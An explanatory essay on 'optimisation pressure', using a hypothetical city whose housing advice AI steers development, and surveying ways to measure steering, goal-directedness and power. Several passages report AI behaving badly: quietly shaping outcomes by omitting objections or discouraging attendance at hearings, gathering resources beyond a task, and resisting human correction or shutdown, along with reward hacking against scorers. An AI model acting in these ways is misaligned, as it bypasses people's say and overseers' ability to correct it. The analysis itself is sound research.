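# Optimisation pressure: how a powerful AI could steer the world without governing it

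## What it means to say that an AI steers the world

Optimisation pressure is influence that raises the probability of outcomes that rank high in some ordering. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use the term to describe how a powerful system could determine the course of events without ruling anyone.

In a hypothetical city, everyone who deals with housing takes advice from the same AI system. A planner asks which sites to survey first, a councillor asks for a summary of the objections to a scheme, a builder asks what sort of block would get through committee, and a resident asks whether Thursday's hearing is worth attending. The system has no vote or office, it gives no orders, and anyone may ignore it. But it ranks housing plans by how short they would make the average journey to work, and this ranking tilts its answers a little, so it puts sites near railway stations early in the survey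 list and tells the builder mostly about tall blocks. Ten years later, most of the city's new homes stand beside the stations. People made each decision for their own reasons and no one chose the overall pattern, but the system steered the city by tilting those decisions towards the plans it ranked highly.

An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, such as one possible housing map of the city. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better, and an *optimisation process* is anything that reliably pushes outcomes up such an ordering. The ranking follows the process's own standard, but the word "preference" doesn't imply feelings or desires. The *target* is the set of outcomes the process pushes towards, here the maps with short journeys. The comparison with what would have happened anyway is part of the definition. If the city would have built beside its stations without any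 advice, because the land there was cheap, the system exerted little or no pressure, even if the result ranks highly in its ordering.

Much of this vocabulary comes from essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, posted in 2008. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a vehicle of any kind. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a car that its owner ranks lower. Human designers therefore had to find an arrangement that works, and such arrangements are a tiny fraction of those possible. The Corolla is optimised without being optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible.

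Chess is a similar example, with plans instead of designs, since few of the legal ways to continue a game lead to a win. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, pushed each game towards positions that counted as wins for it. Natural selection also steers outcomes, although it has no foresight. Its ordering ranks more efficient replicators higher. Shaking a box of atoms will never produce a rabbit, but selection produced rabbits over a few billion years by keeping the chance mutations that helped.

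Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) concedes that calling evolution an optimisation process is an approximation. Neither evolution nor human beings have fully consistent preferences; the label describes the kind of work they do. Sometimes the label doesn't fit at all. *Optimization* gives the example of three gene variants, where A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A. A population that cycles through these variants is not moving up any preference ordering.

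### Knowing the destination without the route

Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at the next junction, but you are confident that it will reach the airport. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) treats this as a strange kind of knowledge that needs explaining, because people ordinarily predict by working forward from the present, step by step. The essay's other example is a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player would make the same guess about either man's next move, but believes that Kasparov is better and so will probably win. That prediction requires knowing what counts as success for Kasparov and that he is good enough to achieve it.

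Someone who knew the AI system's ranking and how widely people followed its advice might forecast the city's housing map quite well, while having no idea what the system would tell the next planner who asked.

One reader of the essay objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end in the hole at the bottom, and gravity is not intelligent. Other readers had a good reply. If you know how the ball behaves at each bumper, you can work out that it will fall without assuming it has a goal, and if the hole is raised above the table, the ball will not reach it. But someone who knows the odds of each of Kasparov's moves still has to know that he plays to win in order to predict the result.

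Another commenter pointed out that a thermostat shows the same pattern as Kasparov. Its owner cannot predict when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and the number of guests, but can predict the temperature. This seems right, and it makes the idea less mysterious. Steering requires making corrections in response to results, but it does not require genius.

It also suggests a test. *Steering systems*, an essay on dangerous AI, asks whether the chess program Stockfish would get round the restriction and still win if someone barred it from certain openings. The council could try something similar by ruling out all land beside the busiest station. If new plans then gather in other places with short journeys, the system is probably steering. If they scatter, the old pattern may have had a more ordinary cause, such as a stock answer that happened to mention stations.

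In the comments on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the more general difficulty that, with enough freedom in guessing at preferences, one can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky answered that a claim about a system's preferences has to yield predictions in advance, or at least leave us more surprised by some outcomes than by others. This fully resolves the difficulty for chess, since everybody agrees beforehand what a win is, but the test is harder to meet in the city. A critic who sees the finished map and then says the system must have favoured it has predicted nothing, so the critic has to write the ranking down first.

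### Why not simply speak of what the AI wants?

*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) explains how Yudkowsky came to think a special vocabulary was worth having, even though many definitions of intelligence already mention achieving goals. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a device that narrowed the range of possible futures by a purely physical effect, without thought or evolution. He looked for what the three had in common and concluded that each was a process that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

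On this account, the word "goal" causes trouble because people who hear it picture someone who wants things. They then ask questions that sound sensible about a person but make little sense about the device in the story, such as whether it will be wise enough to choose better goals, or will realise that its goals are not what its programmers meant. *Optimization* adds that if a machine's outputs lead to everyone's death, it is no comfort that the machine was "not really intelligent". Yudkowsky claims there that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale.

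"Sufficient" goes too far, since how much harm an AI does will also depend on which outcomes it pushes towards and who can resist. A commenter named Roko objected to the step from minds to optimisers. Roko distinguished an agent that sometimes acts to bring about a certain kind of future from one that scores every possible state of the world and always acts for the highest expected score. Roko argued that only the weaker, first description fits all intelligent agents, and Yudkowsky agreed that human beings are not optimisers of the stricter kind. The advice system only has to fit the weaker description to steer the city. It can do so through a consistent bias across many thousands of answers, without a complete scoring of possible worlds or anything inside it resembling a plan for the city.

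How much an AI steers the world is a measure of its power rather than its intelligence. When a reader objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, a man who loses his limbs becomes stupider, Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful. Optimisation power is the ability to shape the world, while intelligence is how efficiently a system uses time, computation, senses and limbs to do it. So a mediocre system that a whole city consults may change the city's housing map more than a brilliant one that nobody consults.

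### Pressure on an AI and pressure by an AI

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "optimisation pressure", usually for something developers do to a model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses it this way to describe what happens when the pressure grows too strong. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, an automatic scorer that stands in for human judgement. Beyond a certain point, the scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls behind.

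*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes three ways to apply optimisation pressure to a model: developers can adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), generate several answers and return the one with the best score, or revise the instructions, examples and memory it works from. Only adjusting the weights changes the model itself.

Both kinds of pressure can be present in the city. Suppose the company behind the advice system asks planners to rate each answer and trains the system on their ratings. The company then puts pressure on the AI to satisfy planners, while the AI's answers put pressure on the housing map towards short journeys. The two targets can differ, and so can the strengths of the two pressures. *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes a related difference between a process that can try out many candidates and keep the best,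 as training does, and one that gets a single path through the world, like a guided missile. A chess program does both, because it searches many possible moves and then plays one real game. The city also has only one history, which makes it hard to tell what the advice changed.

It can matter a great deal whether optimisation pressure is exerted by an AI or on it. The technology writer Jason Crawford (2023) considers pressure on an AI in an essay about the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, since resources and survival help with almost anything. He argues that only extreme optimisation pressure would push an innocent goal that far, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, the AI could keep testing them and gather resources for more tests, because each test makes it slightly more certain that the batch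 meets the specification. Crawford questions why a system would ever face such pressure. He says that people have no economic reason to build such a system and should avoid putting extreme optimisation pressure on any AI.

In Bostrom's example, however, the paperclip maker is applying optimisation pressure to the world rather than being subjected to it. Advice about how hard developers should optimise an AI leaves open how hard the AI will optimise everything else, so it does not justify the reassurance.

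Part of the argument still holds when restated. Businesses do want systems that weigh costs against returns, and Crawford separately recommends limits on resources and warns against unbounded goals, both of which address pressure *by* an AI. The argument then depends on whether developers can reliably build the cost-conscious system they intend to, and Crawford does not show that they can.

The two kinds of pressure may well be linked. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong optimisation of general-purpose systems favours behaviour that keeps many high-scoring courses of action open, including staying in operation and resisting human correction. If they are right, Crawford's advice to go easy on training has some merit after all. But their claim is causal and needs its own evidence.

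Gentle training would not guarantee that an AI system puts little pressure on the world, either. *Steering systems* observes that training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, while a single developer could write the short script that connects the finished model to outside tools and sets it a task. It argues that most of the ability to steer appears at that last stage. Someone could therefore greatly increase the system's pressure on the world without training the model any further.

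A powerful search inside a machine does not amount to steering either. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) contrasts two programs. One solves linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value under linear constraints. It runs an optimisation algorithm, possibly a very good one, but does not push its surroundings in any particular direction. The other is a simple learning agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. It comes to push its environment in a consistent direction, though it does no internal search. Skalse complains that Bostrom, in a passage on software meant only as a tool, moves without explanation from a program that searches well to one that acquires computers and removes the people who might interrupt it.

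Some commenters objected that every computation runs on a physical machine, so a strong enough search for quick answers might find a method that involves acting on the outside world. That is possible, depending on how people build the system. But Skalse replied, persuasively up to a point, that a solver that also tries to stop people from switching it off is doing something different from a plain solver, and that the plain one may be better at solving.

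The world-directed sense is still in academic use. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies a strand of research concerned with AI systems that bring about some target state of affairs in the real world, as distinct from systems that cause harm by accident or error. This strand defines a system as misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world.

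The idea raises the fear that people could lose their say over the future without any conquest, but also the hope that a benevolent AI could make life go better without ruling anyone. Yudkowsky had already proposed a benevolent AI in his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In both cases, the question is whether the people of the city could still resist once they notice where their plans keep ending up.

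## How steering is measured

The people of the city need to know how strongly the advice system steers before they can decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure this. It requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and some way to weigh them. If there are finitely many outcomes, you can count those that rank at least as high as the one achieved and divide by the total. The resulting fraction is the size of the target that the process hit.

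These fractions get tiny very quickly. Even a trillion random shuffles of the letters in a book would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore takes a logarithm, which gives optimisation power in bits:

bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Each extra bit halves the share. A one-in-a-million result is worth about 20 bits, and a one-in-a-trillion result about 40.

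Suppose the council must choose one of eight housing plans, each equally likely to win if nobody interfered. The advice system ranks them by average journey time, and the council adopts the second-best. Two of the eight plans, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result scores 2 bits. The best plan would have scored 3 bits and the worst zero.

Real plans are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, replaces the plain count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the process did nothing. If the city would have chosen one of the top two plans half the time anyway, perhaps because the land by the stations was cheap, the same decision counts as only 1 bit.

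Neither figure shows that anyone steered. A 2-bit result happens by chance one time in four. But suppose ten districts each choose from their own list of eight plans, and all ten adopt one from the top quarter. If the choices are independent, the probability of this is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. Only a pattern like this is good evidence of steering, and the evidence is weaker if the choices are not independent. For example, a strip of cheap land along a railway through all ten districts could lead them to similar plans, which would make the ten results closer to a single result repeated.

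The total number of bits can also mislead, because plans chosen at random add to it. No outcome scores below zero, so a random plan averages about 1.1 bits, and ten of them would total about 11. The one-in-a-million figure applies to all ten districts landing in the top quarter. A total of 20 bits is much easier to reach by chance, because a few lucky draws can make up for the rest.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the measure to a common misuse of p-values. The measure uses the probability of doing at least this well by chance, but we also need to know how likely the actual result would be if someone were steering. Suppose a competent system would secure the best plan nine times out of ten and the second-best only once in fifty, while by default the second-best plan wins one time in eight. The council's choice of the second-best plan is then about six times more likely without such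 a system than with it, so the 2-bit result is evidence against steering by a system that good.

Yudkowsky here makes his demand that claims about preferences yield predictions more exact. A statement of what a process prefers and how powerful it is should shorten the description of everything else that happens by more than the statement's own length. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. He accepts that nobody will be able to calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems, and offers the measure as a standard that practical methods can approximate.

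### What would have happened otherwise

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wrote that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". This is the most serious objection to the measure, and several others are versions of it.

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) concludes that there is not always a clear, objective baseline for measuring optimisation, and that the more you assume about a system, the less surprising its results will be. In one example, space probes land all over a planet hidden by fog, then roll away from their landing spots and gather in clusters. This is surprising until you learn that the planet has craters, but someone with a map of the surface would have expected it. In another example, a rocket carries samples from another planet back to Earth. Its arrival scores much lower if we compare it only with the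 orbits its fuel allows than if we compare it with the sample being anywhere in the space between the two planets.

The advice system's score in the city also depends on what planners would have done without it. They might have received no advice, hired human consultants who liked stations too, or bought a rival AI product with much the same habits. The system might score 2 bits against the first baseline, 1 against the second and almost nothing against the third. Each figure could be correct for its baseline, and the company that sells the system has an obvious reason to prefer the lowest. The baseline also gets harder to estimate over time. After ten years the consulting firms have closed and the planners have forgotten how to do surveys, so switching the system off today would not show how the city would have developed without it.

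The company could estimate the default distribution by removing the ranking from the advice in half the districts, chosen at random, and recording which plans were adopted there. The estimate would be imperfect, since builders work across district boundaries and carry ideas with them, but it would be far better than a guess.

Another objection is that the measure doesn't account for effort. The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best world you could want and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first seems to score enormously higher. Similarly, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the optimisation power of someone who wants a taco depends heavily on where they are.

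However, if the default is someone pressing one of the two buttons at random, choosing the better world scores just 1 bit. It scores more only against a baseline in which the buttons don't exist, and then most of the credit belongs to whoever built them. In the city example, ignoring effort seems right anyway. If the advice system could move ten thousand homes by changing a default setting in the planning software, residents would care about the homes and would hardly be reassured that the change was easy.

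Another objection is that if bits measure surprise, learning how a program works should make its results less surprising, and so make it less of an optimiser. Someone who wrote the program and knew exactly where it would end up would have to give it a score of zero. Another commenter replied that the measure uses the surprise you would feel if you believed no optimiser was present, which doesn't depend on how well you know the optimiser.

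The reply works for knowledge of the advice system, but not for knowledge of the city. Suppose you knew the city well enough to say exactly which plan it would have adopted without the system. If that plan ranks at least as high as the actual one, the default probability of doing this well is 1 and the score is zero. If it ranks lower, the probability is 0 and the score is infinite. You therefore get a finite, nonzero number of bits only if you are uncertain about what would have happened otherwise, and two well-informed people who are uncertain in different ways will get different scores.

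### How much better is better?

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three equally likely plans would save the average commuter zero, three and four minutes respectively. One system secures the three-minute plan every time. Another secures the four-minute plan half the time and otherwise gets the plan that saves nothing. The reliable system saves commuters three minutes on average and the erratic one saves two, but the reliable system scores 0.58 bits while the erratic one averages 0.79.

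In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair defends using a bare ranking. On his view, optimisation just means moving a state up an ordering, and numerical values become necessary when an agent has to choose between gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of a better one. This is a reasonable definition, but residents who want to know how much the steering has changed their lives will want the change in minutes, which a ranking doesn't give.

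The natural fix is to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number instead of a rank. But the standard theory of utility lets us choose the zero point and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If one set of numbers describes a person's choices between gambles, so does any set made by adding a constant to every number or multiplying them all by a positive constant. A sound measure must give the same result whichever set we use. An early attempt by Altair failed this test because it measured how fast expected utility rises relative to its present level. A rise from 10 to 12 is 20 per cent, but if we add 90 to every utility, the same improvement is a rise of 2 per cent.

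The review tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. It then works out what fraction of the expected utility above that minimum comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This takes care of the zero point and the unit, but makes the score depend on outcomes that will never happen. Suppose the eight plans save 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7 minutes. The second-best plan now scores about 1.1 bits. If we add a ninth plan that has no chance of adoption and would cost commuters 1,000 minutes, the score jumps to almost 2 bits, although nothing about the city has changed. (The review describes the effect as making the score arbitrarily low. On its own definition, the score instead drifts back to the one that the bare ranking gave.)

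John Wentworth, another researcher in this area, tried a different route through information theory. An efficient code gives short descriptions to things that a model considers likely. Wentworth's idea was to build a model that treats desirable outcomes as likely, by making the probability of each outcome proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Steering towards good outcomes is then the same as making the world easy to describe in that code. The mathematics is simple:

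description length of an outcome = constant − utility of the outcome

So minimising the average description length is the same as maximising expected utility. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, this is also why the result fails as a measure of optimisation power. Each extra unit of utility always adds one bit. If the city counts each minute saved as one unit, a plan that saves three more minutes gains 3 bits, but if it counts seconds, the same plan gains 180. The equivalence may still help us think about goals, since it turns a preference into a picture of the world that the optimiser is trying to bring about.

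In August 2023 a follow-up to the review gave a proof that explains why the search kept failing. It starts from six conditions that a good measure should meet. The measure should change smoothly, ignore the choice of unit and of zero, give no credit when expected utility stays the same, and give more credit when expected utility is higher. If an action amounts to tossing a coin between two others, its score should be the average of theirs. The proof shows that any measure that meets all six conditions is just expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and with some rule for choosing the unit. Another aim of the search was a measure that offers some insight beyond utility itself, as Shannon's measure of information does for probability, and this result makes that look unlikely.

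Scott Garrabrant suggested avoiding this problem by dropping the condition about coin tosses. His measure looks for the smallest change to the default distribution that would do at least as well as the optimiser did. An AI that reorganised the whole city to save one minute would get little credit if a small change could have done the same. Suppose the city has an even chance of adopting a good plan or a bad one. Raising the chance of the good plan to 90 per cent scores about 0.74 bits, and raising it to 99 per cent scores about 2.3. Making it certain scores infinity, which is awkward when measuring a system that guarantees its outcome. The measure also still depends on the default distribution, so even a perfect treatment of utility would leave the bigger problem unsolved.

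### Systems that recover when disturbed

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition of an optimising system that needs no default distribution. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the program still reaches the right number. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if you changed its data like this.

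A team building a house fits the definition well. Suppose we seal the workers in an enclosure with food, materials, a blueprint and a reason to finish the job. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the workers will put them back the next day. The materials could start almost anywhere in the enclosure, and the workers would still build a house that matches the blueprint.

A ball in a valley also counts as an optimiser, because it rolls back down when pushed to one side. It is a weak one, since a low fence would stop it, and so would reshaping it into a cube. If we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can deal with fences as well. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, also counts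 anything that settles into a stable state as an optimiser, though a boring one, and says that the more interesting optimisers are agents. It concedes that there is still no accepted formal definition.

Rising entropy is a harder test because any closed system drifts towards disorder, which might look like its target. Flint answers that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are already disordered. The supposed target is almost as large as the basin, so the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimiser.

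A commenter responded with the example of a metal bar whose temperature evens out. Only a tiny fraction of the possible temperature patterns along the bar are even, so the bar looks like a strong optimiser if you count patterns. It no longer does if you count arrangements of its atoms, because almost all of them give an even temperature. Someone else pointed out that you can make any basin look as large as you like by adding irrelevant variables that always reset to zero. Flint's definition therefore replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of how to describe the system's states. This seems the easier choice in practice. People in the city could probably agree to describe it by where the homes are, but they might never agree on what would have happened without the AI.

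Flint's definition also doesn't require a separate optimiser. A tree grows towards its full size, and regrows if you cut off a branch, but no one part makes the rest grow. Even its DNA, which is in every cell, can do nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint compares looking for the responsible part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

The council's test of ruling out the land beside the busiest station would show whether planners, builders, residents and the advice system, taken together, are moving towards a target. It wouldn't show whether the AI is responsible, which the residents also want to know. The AI might only be a necessary part of the system, just as a person needs a liver to earn a salary but the liver doesn't optimise the salary.

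Flint calls a system retargetable if a small change to it produces a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. The company could change the system's ranking to favour short walks to a park instead of short journeys. If new homes then begin to gather around parks, the AI's ranking was setting the direction. If they keep gathering around stations, something else was setting it. This experiment is slow, but it is more useful than a score in bits because it shows people where they would have to intervene.

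### Many candidates or a single history

Some of these measurements are much easier than others because selection tries out many candidates, while control gets only a single path. Suppose developers have a model write eight answers and keep the one with the highest score. They can inspect the alternatives, the ranking is explicit, and a random choice among the eight is an obvious baseline, so hardly anyone would dispute that keeping the best counts as 3 bits of optimisation.

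A controller such as a thermostat acts without generating the alternatives to its action. *Selection vs Control* explains that anyone measuring a controller therefore has to construct the paths it did not take, and may also have to infer the ranking of those paths, because a controller need not store one. Plants, for example, pursue complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no explicit target. The city is a control problem in this sense. The council has no complete list of possible cities, so the simple calculation with eight plans was a little misleading.

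The two kinds of process often occur together and can be confused. A planning program may search through thousands of housing maps and choose one that ranks extremely high according to its model of the city. If the model is wrong about where people work, the chosen map may do nothing for journey times. The program would then have achieved many bits of selection within its model but none over actual journey times. Developers can measure selection within the model in an afternoon, but steering has to be measured by the effect on the city itself.

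### Measuring goals

Since nobody can rerun the history of a city, some researchers study a system's behaviour instead of its results, measuring how much a goal helps to predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour.

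The simplest example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To score it, we imagine a range of mice that pursue the cheese with different levels of skill, and assume that each behaves as randomly as its success rate allows. We then find the imaginary mouse whose behaviour best predicts the real one's, and compare those predictions with a coin toss. The improvement is about 0.28 bits per move, compared with one bit for a mouse that always finds the cheese.

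MEG doesn't depend on the units of utility, because the range of imaginary mice covers every level of sensitivity to the reward. If we double the value of cheese, a mouse that is half as sensitive behaves the same way. For the same reason, MEG doesn't measure the size of a system's effect. An adviser whose answers change journey times by a second can score as high as one whose answers change them by an hour. A system that reliably makes things worse by the chosen standard can also score as high as one that reliably makes them better, because both results are unlikely to be accidents.

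MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG on small simulated worlds. In one, an agent crosses a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes it the wrong way. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier by adding goal squares, even though the agent still behaved perfectly. Doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many ways of behaving do well. When they let an algorithm search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

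The score depends on which variables we choose to measure. If we measure a language model against the text it writes, we can always find a goal that fits perfectly, which is to write exactly that text. If we leave out the variable that a system really affects, the score may be misleadingly low. For example, someone who studied the advice system's effect on building heights could miss its effect on journeys. The method also requires running different behaviours in the same environment, and the calculation may be impossible in a large environment.

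Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such problems are too fundamental to fix. A mouse in a maze may want this cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and each goal predicts the same behaviour. If two mice are watching each other and one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

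Every score depends on a model, but some models are better than others. The goals "short journeys" and "homes near stations" may fit the city's past equally well, but they make different predictions once a fast bus line opens on the other side of town. We can distinguish many rival goals by changing the circumstances and checking which prediction still holds. Cases with several agents are harder because planners, builders and residents all respond to the advice and to each other, and no existing measure of goal-directedness deals with anything on that scale.

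Researchers have now begun to apply these ideas to language models. A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

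A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, however modest. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with up to five simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. The models could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained some error. The researchers also tested each skill separately to estimate how well a model would do if it used all its skills together.

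Most models scored below 1. They were often reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but worse when it was one step in building a tower, because they took too few measurements. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Separating ability from effort is still useful, although a weak adviser that used its full ability would score 1 without steering anything very far.

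Behaviour alone can also mislead, because a system with a hidden goal may behave well while that suits it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, had to find its way through simulated mazes to a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how a particular maze looked.

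The model was also easily distracted by a useless key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that getting the key was its goal.

The researchers trained small programs called probes to read what the model was tracking from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A mistaken move can therefore be a sensible response to an error in the map, which is impossible to tell without looking inside the model. But this was a 20-billion-parameter model with a full view of its maze. It would be much harder to find a map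 of a whole housing market inside an advice system and show that the system acts on it.

### Measuring influence without a target

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, whatever the agent wants. It is defined as the greatest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could carry about the later state of the world. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why the definition uses the greatest possible amount. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same result and one leads to a different result. If the agent chose at random, its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits of information, because it would rarely choose the unusual action. But it can still choose between two distinct results, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

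Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted the idea to agents that read and write text. They measured the influence an agent has through the actions it tends to take, not the most it could have. Their method, EELMA, trains a network on records of an agent's behaviour to estimate how much knowing the agent's latest action improves predictions of a later state. In a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the estimates came close to values calculated directly.

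The researchers then applied the method to agents that browse simulated websites. In three of four kinds of task, agents with more empowerment also tended to succeed more often. On one site, the agent had to find a password and log in as an administrator. Its empowerment score rose sharply when it typed a valid password and stayed low when it typed an invalid one, although nothing in the method specified that passwords mattered. The method might therefore help people notice when an AI gains access to something important.

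High scores didn't always mean useful control. One model did badly on its tasks but scored well because it kept visiting real websites outside the test. In a simulation of a shop's customer service, the smallest models scored highest because they invented invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

The method has a more basic limitation as a measure of steering, because it relies on variation in what the agent does. Suppose the advice system gave every builder the same answer, one that favoured tall blocks by the station. We would already know the answer, so learning it would not help us predict the future, and the system would score zero. Yet the system might be steering the city strongly compared with a world in which builders received no such advice. Yudkowsky's measure would detect this if someone could supply the default distribution.

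Song and colleagues also acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence on other people's beliefs and decisions. This omission matters a great deal for the city, where the advice system affects housing only through what people come to believe and decide. Economists and computer scientists have a separate measure, performative power, for a firm's influence over the people who use its algorithms.

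## Steering told apart from governing, controlling and having power

The company behind the city's advice system could change the system's ranking at any time. This gives it power over where people live even if it never makes a change, because power is a capacity. In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Steering, by contrast, means actually pushing outcomes towards a target. A chess program steers, but only within a game, so it has no power over anyone in Lazar's sense.

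Influence is a broader term than steering and covers any effect on what happens. A rumour of flooding might send house buyers away from the river in spring, and a second rumour might send them back in autumn. Both rumours influence the housing market, but together they don't push it in any consistent direction.

Controlling something means being able to choose its state from several possibilities and correct it when it drifts. A railway signaller who sets the points by tossing a coin controls where each train goes, but doesn't steer the trains towards any target. The advice system steers without control, since the council can reject any plan and sometimes does.

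Governing means directing people through rules or orders that are addressed to them and claim authority over them. It is usually a way of steering. When the council forbids tall blocks near the cathedral, it makes a low skyline more likely. But if no builder wanted to build one there anyway, the rule has no effect on the skyline, so the council is governing but not steering. The advice system steers but doesn't govern, because it gives no orders.

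People resist governing and steering in different ways. Residents can break a rule, challenge it in court or vote out the councillors who made it, but they have no rule to break when an AI slightly tilts many thousands of its answers.

### Power without a visible decision

One well-known way of studying power, checking whose preferences prevail on key issues, would miss the advice system. In a study published in 1961, the political scientist Robert Dahl and his colleagues used this method to test whether a ruling elite ran the American city of New Haven. Different groups won on different issues, so they concluded that there was no such elite. A similar study of the housing decisions would find councillors, builders and residents each winning some of the arguments. The AI system would not appear in the results, because it has no vote and takes no side.

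The political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) calls this the one-dimensional view of power, and adds two more dimensions. One is control of the agenda, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described in 1962. In a passage quoted in *Lukes on power* (2010), they attribute power to any person or group that "consciously or unconsciously" creates barriers to the public airing of a conflict. The advice system creates such a barrier if it leaves an awkward objection out of the councillor's summary, or tells a resident that Thursday's hearing isn't worth attending. If the same standard applies to software, the system has power whether or not it meant to create the barrier.

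Lukes's other addition is the power to shape what people want, which prevents conflict from arising. After ten years of hearing mostly about tall blocks, residents may come to prefer flats by the station and vote for them.

This third dimension is the hardest to establish. If everyone is content, an observer can't easily tell whether someone shaped their wishes or the flats are just good. To find out, we would need to know what the residents would have wanted otherwise, which is the problem of the default distribution again. The anthropologist James Scott doubted that power shapes people's wishes this deeply. He studied slavery, serfdom and other extreme forms of domination, and argued that people under them pretend to consent in public while dissenting in private. If residents praise the station flats at hearings and complain about them at home, the system has moved the homes without changing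 what people want.

Lukes is mainly concerned with power that damages the interests of the people subject to it, but steering need not damage anyone's interests. If shorter journeys make residents better off, the advice system steers them without exercising this kind of power over them, though it may still have no right to steer them.

### From nudges to hypernudges

Someone can steer people without taking away any of their options. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "choice architecture" for the way options are arranged. A nudge is a feature of that arrangement that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. In one of their examples, a cafeteria manager puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake, and more customers take fruit.

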